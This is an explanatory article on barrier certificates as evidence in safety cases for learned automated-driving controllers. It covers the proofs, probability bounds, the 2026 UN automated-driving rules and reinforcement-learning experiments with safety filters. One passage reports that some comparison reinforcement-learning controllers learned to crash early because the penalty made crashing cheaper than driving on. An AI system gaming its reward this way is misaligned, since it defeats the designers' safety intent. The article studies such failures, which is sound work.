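# Barrier certificates as quantitative evidence in safety cases for learned autonomous driving

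## What barrier certificates, learned controllers and safety cases are

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that proves a moving system stays inside a region its designers regard as safe. Some certificates rule out leaving the region, while others put an upper limit on the probability of leaving it. The method rests on a 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie extended it to hybrid systems, in which smooth motion mixes with sudden switches of mode. Engineers have applied barrier certificates to walking robots, teams of mobile robots and adaptive cruise control.

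These functions have entered debates about automated driving for two reasons. Some developers now train the software that steers and brakes, so engineers can't read through it to see why it would behave safely. Regulators have also begun to ask manufacturers for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of relying on a fixed list of tests. A certificate trained together with the driving software seems well suited as evidence for a safety case, but its strength depends on the proof's assumptions and on whether anyone besides the developer has checked them.

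### One car following another

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at speed v, with a gap of s metres to the car ahead, the leader, whose speed is w. The state is the set of numbers that describe the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment, here v, s and w. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes. In this example, the gap shrinks at the rate v − w, and v changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. The controller computes a from the state, using either a formula or a neural network.

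Suppose the safety rule is that the car stays at least t seconds behind the leader. The barrier for this rule is

h = s − t·v

and the safe set consists of all states in which h is zero or more. With t = 2 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs a gap of 60 metres. At 70 metres h is 10. At 55 metres h is −5, and the car has broken the rule. Real regulations contain requirements of this type: *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites the following-distance clause in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, as a specific requirement that assessors need to check in a large number of scenarios.

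A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. On a plot with the gap on the horizontal axis and the car's speed on the vertical axis, the line h = 0 rises from the origin, and the safe set lies below it and to the right. Suppose an arrow at each point on the line shows which way the state is moving. If no arrow crosses to the unsafe side, the car cannot leave the safe set, because it would have to cross the line to do so. The exact conditions are a little stricter. This is useful because engineers can check one boundary instead of every possible journey.

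The arrows depend on the rate at which h changes, w − v − t·a. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the leader at 25, with h at zero, the car can stop h falling by braking mildly, at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the leader is travelling at 6 metres per second, the required braking is 12, more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on dry tarmac. If the car brakes at 8 instead, h falls to −4 metres after one second and returns to zero after two. The cars come no closer than 24 metres, provided that the leader holds its speed. So this simple h works as a barrier only if something rules out states that require more braking than the car can deliver, such as an assumption about how much slower the leader can be. A negative h means that the car has broken the distance rule, but it may still be far from a crash.

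A barrier certificate in the strict sense takes the controller as fixed. The engineer substitutes the controller's command for a and checks that h meets the required conditions in all the relevant states. The result applies only to that controller, so if the developer retrains the network, the engineer has to repeat the check.

A control barrier function instead requires that, in each safe state, some command within the power of the brakes and engine keeps h from falling too fast. The rate of fall may be at most k times the present value of h, where k is a response parameter. A safety filter applies this condition while the car is driving. It lets the controller's command through if the command satisfies the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest one that does, which a small optimisation can find many times a second.

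Suppose k is 0.5 per second, h is 10 metres, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the leader at 25. Then h may fall at up to 5 metres per second. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, h would fall at 7 metres per second, so the filter cuts the acceleration to zero. If k were 1 per second, the filter would allow the same command, and the car would brake later. The proof covers any controller behind the filter, including one the developer has just retrained, provided the filter can always find a permitted command and the sensors measure s, v and w correctly.

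### Why a well-trained controller is not yet a safe one

A learned controller is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning is a common way to train it. The network drives in a simulator. At each step it picks an acceleration, and the simulator computes the next state and a numerical reward. Progress adds a little to the reward, harsh braking reduces it, and a collision incurs a large penalty. Over many thousands of drives, the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the average total reward per drive.

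That average reflects only the states the drives visited. Two networks that give the same commands in all of those states get the same average reward, even if one brakes and the other accelerates in some other state. Rare events also barely change the average. Suppose the leader makes an emergency stop in one drive out of 100,000, the controller crashes every time this happens, and a crash deducts 1,000 points. These crashes lower the average reward by a hundredth of a point, too little to notice on a training curve.

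A barrier that is itself a trained network may satisfy its conditions at every sampled state but violate them at states in between. It is only a candidate barrier until someone has checked the conditions over the whole region.

### Safety cases and the UN rules of 2026

The British standards body BSI, in its vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The usual definition is close to this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automatically reviewing safety cases, describes a hierarchy of claims in which concrete evidence supports the lower claims, which in turn support the higher ones.

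For the example car, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on dry motorways up to 110 km/h. Those roads, speeds and weather make up its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. One supporting claim would be that the car keeps its time gap. The argument for that claim could use the barrier h, and the evidence would then include the proof and brake tests showing that the car can slow down as hard as the proof assumes.

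Engineers often draw these hierarchies in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses boxes and arrows to show goals, strategies and evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good or sufficient. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), developers of driver assistance could make their case by consolidating the documents that standards call for, but this no longer works for automated driving, because someone has to argue how each item contributes to safety.

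On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving as two regulations under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals of new vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain for Canada in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

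Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will not enter into force if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected within about a month, but the six-month period rules that out for No. 185. A UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave a date of January 2027, which fits the notice much better.

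Both instruments apply to systems that can do all of the driving within a defined operational design domain. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, this requires a safety management system and a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence that an approval authority or designated assessor can review. A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a regulation-tracking site.

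The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's lobby, published a critique of the January draft that is probably the most useful public document on its details. According to the critique, the draft calls for an independent review of the safety case but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Manufacturers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but no clause sets how many scenarios are enough. Authorities may run their own confirmatory tests.

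The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers with suitable separation, and doubts that any government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in as much depth as the draft proposes. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the same draft, warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Consumer Reports has the stronger argument when the evidence is a barrier certificate, because a reader who sees only the final theorem cannot tell whether the braking figure it relies on was right.

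It is unclear whether the rules provide for formal proof. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, listed the draft's contents in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which mentions the manufacturer's testing environment and a "valid Safety Case" but no proofs. UN News and Sandhu and colleagues describe the evidence as simulation, track tests and road trials, also without mentioning formal proof. Summaries like these could easily omit a clause on mathematical evidence. Since the rules set outcomes and leave much of the method to the manufacturer, a proof would probably be admissible as one item in a safety case. It could hardly be the only item, since Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, reads the rules as treating no single validation method as sufficient.

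The framework suits certificates in one respect. Sandhu and colleagues report that it assumes the software does no learning in the vehicle that changes how it drives. A proof about the controller therefore continues to apply until the next software update.

Other parts are still unsettled. Guidance on how manufacturers should show that they meet the requirements could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists working papers from autumn 2026. A British paper identifies requirements in No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper discusses whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, need their own requirements because it is hard to understand their decisions or trace the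 cause of an accident.

### Three numbers that go by the same name

"Quantitative evidence" can mean quite different things, and a safety case for the example car might well contain all of them.

An example of a proved probability bound is that, from any starting state with h of at least 10 metres, the probability that h goes negative within the next minute is at most 0.001. The bound follows from a theorem about systems with random disturbances and covers every starting state in the stated range, including those no test has reached. It has no confidence level because it involves no sampling. But it holds only for the leader's random behaviour in the model. If real leaders brake harder than that, the bound doesn't apply to real traffic.

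A statistical estimate can give the same figure. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 independent drives and h stays positive in all of them. If the true failure rate were 0.001 per drive or more, 3,000 drives without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. This method doesn't require a formula for how leaders behave, but it does require the test drives to be a fair sample of the drives the car will face. It also bounds only the average failure rate across drives, so a controller that fails every time in one rare state can still pass.

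Another kind of figure is the measured margin, such as a smallest observed h of 4 metres over a week on a test track. It involves no probability, and next week's figure could be lower. A shrinking margin is still a fair warning sign, though it doesn't give a crash rate. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, also in the GlobalAutoRegs listing, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, a more familiar measure, scored 0.832. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

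None of the three has an official figure to meet. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports agree on little else in the draft, but both object that it makes the careful human driver the standard without giving objective criteria for measuring equivalence. A manufacturer with a bound of 0.001 per minute would still have to argue that this is low enough.

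## What the mathematical theorems guarantee

A proved bound on the probability of leaving the safe set, such as 0.001, follows from a few inequalities, and the proofs need little more than basic calculus and averages. The simplest theorems assume no randomness and prove that the system never leaves the safe set.

### Systems without randomness

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, worked with a function B that is high where there is danger, the reverse of h in the car-following example. B is a barrier certificate if

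- B ≤ 0 at every state in which the system may start,
- B > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- B never increases as the system moves.

Along any trajectory from a permitted starting state, B begins at zero or below and never rises, so it never becomes positive. B is positive at every unsafe state, so the trajectory never reaches one. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, B must not increase under any disturbance in a stated range.

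The last condition is stricter than necessary. With B = −h, the example car would have to brake as soon as it began to catch up with a slower leader, even from 300 metres away. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore also give a looser version, which requires only that B not increase at states where B = 0. As they state it, this version does not always prevent B from becoming positive. Suppose a point moves along a line at speed 1 and B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0, so the condition holds. But B still goes from negative to positive as the point passes x = 0.

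*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) closes the gap with a strict inequality, which requires B to be decreasing wherever B = 0. An assessor should find out which version a safety case relies on. The most restrictive version, in which B never increases anywhere, is easier to compute with because a weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so standard convex optimisation can search for one.

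### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

With ḣ for the rate of change of h, the condition for a control barrier function is

ḣ ≥ −k·h

and the proof takes three lines. Let τ be the time elapsed, and multiply h by e^(kτ). The product changes at the rate e^(kτ)·(ḣ + k·h), which the condition makes zero or more. So the product never drops below its starting value h(0), and therefore

h(τ) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kτ).

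If the barrier function h starts above zero and its rate of change never falls below −kh, h stays above zero. With k at 0.5 per second and h starting at 10 metres, the lower bound on h is about 3.7 metres after two seconds and 0.07 metres after ten.

In the example car ḣ equals w − v − t·a, so the condition amounts to a ceiling on acceleration:

a ≤ (w − v)/t + (k/t)·(s − t·v).

In *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues programmed this ceiling into a Toyota RAV4, with t at 2 seconds and k at 0.1 per second. When h is 10 metres and the leader is 5 metres per second slower, the example car could hold its speed with k at 0.5 per second, but their settings would make it brake at 2 metres per second squared.

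The inequality also applies when the car is already outside the safe set. Suppose another driver cuts in and h drops to −20 metres. As long as the car can obey the ceiling, the theorem guarantees that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kτ). With k = 0.1, it halves about every seven seconds or faster.

Software acts in steps, so many proofs use a step-by-step version of the barrier condition. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires B at the next step to be at most (1 − λ) times its current value, where 0 < λ ≤ 1. If B is zero or negative now, it will therefore be zero or negative at the next step too. The paper's model adds random noise to the sensor readings, and the inequality must hold for every value the noise can take. With enough noise, some value will violate the inequality, and then it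 is possible to prove only a probability of safety.

### The probability of ever leaving

Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas extended certificates to random systems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). For a system that moves in steps, Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, sets these conditions:

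- B ≥ 0 at every state,
- B ≥ 1 at every state outside the safe set, and
- from every state in the safe set, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than B now.

The probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most B(start), the value of B at the starting state.

A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. If the gambler starts with £1, plays only such games and can't borrow, the chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The general result is Ville's inequality, and the case needed here has a short proof.

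1. Freeze the state at the moment the car first leaves the safe set. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use the same device. Freezing makes no difference to whether the car has left, and a frozen B stays constant, so now the expected value of B never rises from any state.
2. It follows that after n steps the expected value of B is still at most B(start).
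3. Let p be the probability that the car has left by step n. In those cases B is frozen at 1 or more, and in all other cases it is at least 0. So the expected value of B is at least p.
4. Combining the two, p is at most B(start). This holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever leaving.

In a toy model, h is a whole number of metres that rises by one with probability 0.6 or falls by one with probability 0.4 at each step. Let B = (2/3)^(h+1), which equals 1 at h = −1, the first unsafe value. A rise multiplies B by 2/3 and a fall multiplies it by 3/2, so the expected next value is (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2)·B, which is exactly B. If h starts at 10, B starts at about 0.012, so by the theorem the chance that h ever goes negative is at most 1.2%, however long the journey.

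This holds for the toy car because its gap tends to grow for ever. A real car settles at some following distance, so its chance of having left the safe set grows with time. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that if Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, is added at every step, the probability of staying safe for ever is generally zero. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) likewise notes that small tail probabilities accumulate. With a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set at each step and ten steps a second, the car has less than a 3% chance of staying safe for 100 hours. Its probability of staying safe for ever is zero, so any valid B must start at 1 or higher.

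### An hour of driving

The usual remedy is to bound the probability over a fixed time. Steinhardt and Tedrake studied this problem for robots in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. The finite-time condition allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c, the drift allowance, at each step, while the stricter condition allows no rise. According to *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024), this makes certificates more practical, because few systems meet the stricter condition.

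Only step 2 of the proof changes. After T steps the expected value of B is at most B(start) + c·T, so

probability of leaving within T steps ≤ B(start) + c·T.

Suppose B(start) is 0.001, c is 0.000001 and the controller takes ten steps a second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so c·T is 0.036 and the bound is 0.037. About 97% of the bound comes from c·T, so halving B(start) would lower it only to 0.0365, while halving c would lower it to 0.019. The bound rises to 0.361 after ten hours and passes 1 after about 28 hours, when it no longer gives any information about the risk.

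If the safety case needs a bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour, c must be below 10⁻⁷/36,000, or about 3·10⁻¹², even if B(start) is zero. Neural networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding alone can shift a value near 1 by about 6·10⁻⁸, which is roughly 20,000 times the limit on c. A check of the drift condition at this precision therefore has to account for rounding.

An hourly bound depends on the state in which the hour begins, so it can't be used as a failure rate for every hour. The bound of 0.037 applies to an hour that begins with B at most 0.001. The next hour begins in whatever state the car has reached. If the car is then close behind a truck and B is 0.3, the bound for that hour is 0.336.

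A variant of the condition gives a bound that never reaches 1. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a family of conditions that includes this case: if B rises on average by at most c·(1 − B) per step, the bound is

1 − (1 − B(start))·(1 − c)^T.

With the same numbers this gives 0.036 for one hour, hardly an improvement, but 0.64 for 28 hours.

### Bounds that are true but useless

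The constant function B = 1 meets all the stochastic conditions for any system, but it proves only that the probability of leaving the safe set is at most 1. Knowing that a valid certificate exists is therefore of little use without knowing the probability bound it proves.

Laurenti and Lahijanian show how much the bound depends on the choice of B. Their system is a point on a line that starts within 0.25 of zero and moves at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the point must stay inside it for ten steps. The obvious barrier is 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside. Its initial value is 0, but a point right at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving on the next step, so c has to be 0.5. Over ten steps, this bounds the probability of leaving by 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A fourth-degree polynomial that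 rises gradually towards the edge gives a probability of at least 0.8275 that the point stays inside.

The polynomial's bound of 17% is still far above the actual chance of leaving, which is about 1%. This is mainly because c has to cover the worst state in the safe set, and the formula applies that worst case at every step, although the point spends most of its time near the middle. A car has the same problem if a single rare state, such as a small gap at high speed on a wet road, sets c for the whole drive.

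Chen and colleagues identify another reason the bounds are loose. Working backwards from the last step, they compare the barrier's bound at each step with the exact probability of leaving the safe set in the remaining time. Existing conditions require this comparison to hold even at states that are already unsafe, where the exact probability is 1. This restricts the constants for no benefit, so they relax the conditions and get tighter bounds.

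Another method divides the states into small cells and computes a probability for each. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that its result converges to the exact answer as the cells shrink, a guarantee that barriers based on a drift allowance lack. This method requires more computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Whether every safe system has a certificate

So far the theorems run from certificate to safety. Converse theorems run the other way, from safety to the existence of a certificate.

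Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, illustrate barrier certificates with a system of four states. The system starts in state 1, state 4 is unsafe, and the possible moves are from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate gives each state a value, which must not rise in any move but must be higher at state 4 than at state 1. No certificate exists here because the system is unsafe: it can reach state 4 from state 1 through state 2. If the last move went from 4 to 2 instead, the system would be safe, and the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 for states 1 to 4 would form a certificate. In a finite system like this one, a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe.

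For continuous motion, Prajna and Rantzer's theorem also assumes that some function strictly decreases along every trajectory through the region. No function can decrease where the system's state remains constant. This happens in steady following, when the gap and both speeds stay the same, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the example car in its most ordinary situation. Prajna and Rantzer suggest excluding a small area around the constant state from the analysis, which works under certain conditions.

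Ratschan removes this obstacle by assuming robust safety, which means the system stays safe even if its rates of change are always slightly off. If the safe set is also bounded and the starting states are clearly separated from the unsafe ones, a certificate exists. Some safe systems have no certificate, but when the last two conditions hold, an arbitrarily small error could make any such system unsafe, and a safety case for a car could hardly rely on that kind of safety.

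For systems with randomness, Xue proves that the probability of staying safe forever from a given state is at least 1 − q if and only if some B meets the stochastic conditions and is at most q at that state. The proof uses the exact probability of leaving the safe set as the barrier. This probability is never negative, equals 1 outside the safe set, and inside the set equals its own expected next value. The result doesn't help much in practice, because the developer can't compute the exact probability.

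*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives a result closer to something a developer could use. If the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time is strictly below the target, a polynomial certificate exists. For systems described by polynomials, and under some further technical conditions, a search through increasing degrees will eventually find one, though the degree may be too high for any computer to handle. The theorem also assumes that noise acts on the state in every direction. In the example car, the gap changes at exactly w − v, with no noise of its own, so the model would need modifying before the theorem applied.

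A failed search for a certificate is weak evidence of danger, because the developer may have tried polynomials of too low a degree or too small a network, or run out of time. Zhi and colleagues tested a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. With a little sensor noise, their search for a certificate of complete safety timed out, although none of their simulated runs failed. A second search, under looser conditions that span several steps, succeeded on the same system. With three times the noise, the search also timed out, and they recorded 207 failed runs.

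### The premises

- The model gives the correct motion from every state in the region.
- The state in the model includes everything that affects what happens next.
- The controller receives the true state, or the model includes the measurement error.
- The controller in the car is the one in the proof.
- With a safety filter, some command within the car's power meets the condition at every safe state.
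- The brakes and engine carry out each command as the model assumes.
- Disturbances stay within the stated range or follow the stated probability distribution.
- The barrier conditions hold at every required state, including those nobody sampled.
- The journey begins in a permitted starting state.
- The journey lasts no longer than T steps, if the bound has a time limit.
- The car does not leave and re-enter the safe set between steps.
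- The safe set contains no state that counts as a failure.

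## Training a controller and its barrier by reinforcement learning

Researchers use barriers in reinforcement learning as filters on the controller's commands, as part of the reward, or as a second neural network that learns alongside the controller. Many published systems combine these designs. When a paper reports that its car never crashed, the reader needs to know whether a filter was running during the test. If it was, the result applies to the controller and filter together, and a safety case can use it only for a car in which the filter always runs. If the filter was off, the result applies to the controller alone.

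### A fixed barrier around a learning controller

In the simplest design, an engineer writes the barrier before training begins and never changes it. The filter checks each command before the simulator applies it, and the controller learns from the resulting state and reward. The car can explore without crashing if the barrier is valid for the simulated car.

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) tests this design on a simulated two-lane road. Each lane has a lead car that starts 100 to 500 metres ahead and, within five seconds, picks a new speed between 0 and 70 miles per hour. The learning car earns more reward the closer its speed stays to 70, and it may change lanes to overtake. The barrier relies on a fixed evasive manoeuvre, in which the car brakes at a known rate and steers parallel to the road. This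 manoeuvre satisfies the barrier condition from any state where h is zero or more, so the filter always has a permitted command in those states.

The simplest filter replaces every unsafe command with the manoeuvre. The most elaborate trains an extra network to suggest a safe command close to the original. That network sometimes suggests unsafe commands, so a second check searches for a safe compromise between the proposed command and the manoeuvre. Both filters had zero violations throughout training, while all five comparison algorithms, which had no barrier, had many. The simplest filter earned about as much reward as the best of the five. The elaborate one earned more, but took 77 seconds per round of training instead of 26.

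Some of the comparison algorithms learned to crash early. They received a one-point penalty for each unsafe state, and a crash ended the drive, so crashing early led to a smaller total penalty than a long drive with many small violations.

Squires and colleagues kept the filter on, so the zero they report is evidence for the barrier and the manoeuvre, regardless of what the network had learned. The result also depends on the simulated lead vehicles, which never brake harder than 2.87 metres per second squared. A real car in an emergency stop can brake almost three times as hard.

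Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, went further and removed the filter after training. The experiment used drone recordings of German motorways, cut into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds. In each, the learning car replaces one recorded vehicle and has to reach that vehicle's final position. Wang trained one controller without a filter, one with a filter, and one with a filter and a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's corrections. The table gives the results on the 30% of scenarios kept for testing.

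| How the controller was trained | Filter in the test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Off | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Filter | On | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| Filter | Off | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Filter and penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| Filter and penalty | Off | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |

When tested without a filter, the controller trained with one crashed almost ten times as often as the controller trained without one. Wang attributes this to the controller never encountering a risky situation during training. The filter corrected its dangerous commands, so training did not discourage it from proposing them. Adding the penalty discouraged these commands and reduced the collision rate without the filter to 4.33%, still slightly higher than after ordinary training.

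Wang also ran the controllers in a traffic simulator with interactive scenarios, where the filter reduced performance more. The unfiltered controller reached its goal in 88% of drives and collided in 0.89%. With the filter on, there were no collisions, but the car reached its goal in only 69% of drives, or 82% if training had included the penalty.

A developer who relies on a filter therefore has to show that it acts on every command. If a fault disables the filter, the controller may be far more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

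### When a filtered car still breaks the rules

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, simulated a junction without traffic lights and counted collisions and breaches of traffic rules as violations. In traffic of 20 vehicles per kilometre, their car committed a violation in 4.5% of drives with the filter and 10.1% without it. In a harder test, which involved left turns across traffic of 30 vehicles per kilometre, the rates were 7.9% and 15.5%. A standard reinforcement-learning controller had rates of 21.1% and 35.3% in the same two tests.

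The filter lowered the average speed from 7.8 to 7.3 metres per second in the first test and from 7.5 to 6.7 in the second. Even so, the filtered car completed slightly more of its journeys, and its average reward was higher.

The filter's design explains why it doesn't eliminate violations. Its barrier assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, but at a junction they often don't. Li and colleagues chose the filter's settings by searching for the lowest violation rate in simulation, without proving that a permitted command always exists. The filter also loosens its condition whenever the controller's estimated uncertainty is below its 95th percentile. This can let h fall below zero, so the proof of forward invariance no longer applies.

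They loosened the condition for a practical reason. With a fixed condition, the car froze in 86% of drives in the first test and completed only 9%. It still committed violations in 4.6% of drives, so the fixed condition was no safer in that test than the loosened one.

The version without a filter is a separately trained controller, so the comparison shows what the whole system gains from a filter. It doesn't show how the filtered car's network would drive without the filter. Wang's result suggests that this network could do worse than 10.1%.

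An ordinary barrier condition checks only the next step, so in dense traffic it can allow a car into a state where no available braking or steering satisfies it. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) instead predict what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and use the smallest margin anywhere in that prediction as the barrier's value. A car that is safe by this measure can always continue with the braking plan, so a permitted command always exists.

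On real-world maps of a roundabout and an intersection, this filter prevented every collision that the unsafe controllers would have had. In a test based on recordings of 1,264 human drivers at a roundabout, the filtered controllers cut the median travel time by 14% without a collision. The guarantee assumes that the automated vehicles all cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay, conditions that ordinary traffic doesn't meet.

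### Putting the barrier in the reward

A barrier can also guide training without correcting any command. For the example car, let

ψ = ḣ + k·h

so that a command meets the barrier condition when ψ is zero or more. The training algorithm then subtracts from the reward a penalty of

min(1, max(0, −ψ/ψ₀))

where ψ₀ sets how large a breach earns the full penalty. Suppose h is 10 metres, k is 0.5 per second, and the controller's command would make h fall at 7 metres per second. Then ψ is −2, and with ψ₀ at 4 the penalty is 0.5. A collision penalty arrives only after a crash, while this one tells the controller at once which command was too aggressive.

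Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used this penalty to train controllers for miniature connected vehicles, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, at a simulated four-way intersection. For comparison, they trained other controllers with penalties for being too close to another vehicle or for a short time to collision. In each 60-second test, a controller earned one point for every vehicle that left by its intended exit and lost one for every collision, with a further deduction for harsh driving.

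The best controller trained with the barrier penalty scored 8.5, compared with 7.7 for the best one trained on time to collision and 4.5 for the best one trained on distance. Averaged over all the settings tried, the scores were 7.2 for the barrier penalty, −2.3 for time to collision and −2.8 for distance. The barrier penalty was therefore much easier to tune, but it scored only modestly higher than time to collision when both were tuned well.

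No filter acted during these tests, so the scores measure the learned controllers alone. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a filter would have intervened. The result was 1.3% for the best barrier-trained controller, compared with 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The main score would be of little use in a safety case because it combines exits and collisions into one number. Ignoring harsh driving, a score of 8 could mean eight exits and no collisions, or eleven exits and three collisions.

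Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such controllers "safety-informed" at best. The penalty is only one term in the total reward, so enough reward for progress can outweigh it, and the controller can still issue unsafe commands. In Kim's simulations of a robot moving through a crowd, a barrier-based reward improved behaviour but did not establish formal safety. For this reason, Hegde and Bouroche (2024), in *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, keep a filter and use the reward to reduce how often it has to correct the controller, though their design assumes perfect communication and a road with only connected vehicles.

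### Training both networks together

When nobody can write a suitable barrier by hand, a second network can learn the barrier h while the controller learns to drive. Training reduces a loss that measures how badly the networks violate the barrier conditions at sampled states. In the formulas below, s is a sampled state, s′ is the state one step later under the learned controller, and λ is the largest fraction by which h may fall in one step.

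- h must be zero or more at every starting state, so L₁ is the sum of max(0, −h(s)) over sampled starting states.
- h must be negative at every unsafe state, so L₂ is the sum of max(0, h(s) + δ) over sampled unsafe states, where δ is a small positive margin.
- h must not fall too fast inside the safe set, so L₃ is the sum of max(0, (1 − λ)·h(s) − h(s′)) over sampled states with h(s) ≥ 0.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses terms similar to L₁ and L₂, and trains until the loss is zero at every sampled state or the maximum number of passes is reached.

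Suppose the example car takes ten steps a second and λ is 0.05. If h is 10 metres, h must be at least 9.5 at the next step. A command that makes h fall at 7 metres per second brings h down to 9.3 and adds 0.2 to L₃. Training can remove that 0.2 by changing the controller, so that the car stops accelerating, or by changing the barrier network, so that its values at the two states are closer together. L₁ and L₂ depend only on the barrier network, and the controller is also trained on its usual reward.

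A stochastic barrier B must satisfy a condition on its expected next value, which makes the loss harder to compute. Suppose B is 0.5 now and will be 0 or 1 at the next step with equal probability. Its expected next value is 0.5, so the condition holds with no drift allowance. But a loss computed from one random next state is 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so it averages 0.25 even though the true violation is zero. Cao and colleagues note this bias in their own training method and conclude that the barrier it produces is not necessarily a valid certificate.

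Many methods add a loop that looks for states where the trained barrier fails:

1. Train the networks until the loss is zero at every sampled state.
2. Search the whole region for a counterexample, a state that breaks one of the conditions.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training set and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when a solver proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out.

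In 2022 researchers built this loop into actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses commands and another, the critic, estimates the future reward from them. The program has a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the actor, the critic and a barrier network together. The verifier first runs many simulations to see whether the actor reaches its goal, then uses an optimisation solver to check the barrier conditions. The program adds failed runs to the experience from which the actor and critic learn, and adds counterexamples to the barrier's training states. A successful solver check proves that the barrier conditions hold for the model, but the simulations can't prove that the actor always reaches its goal.

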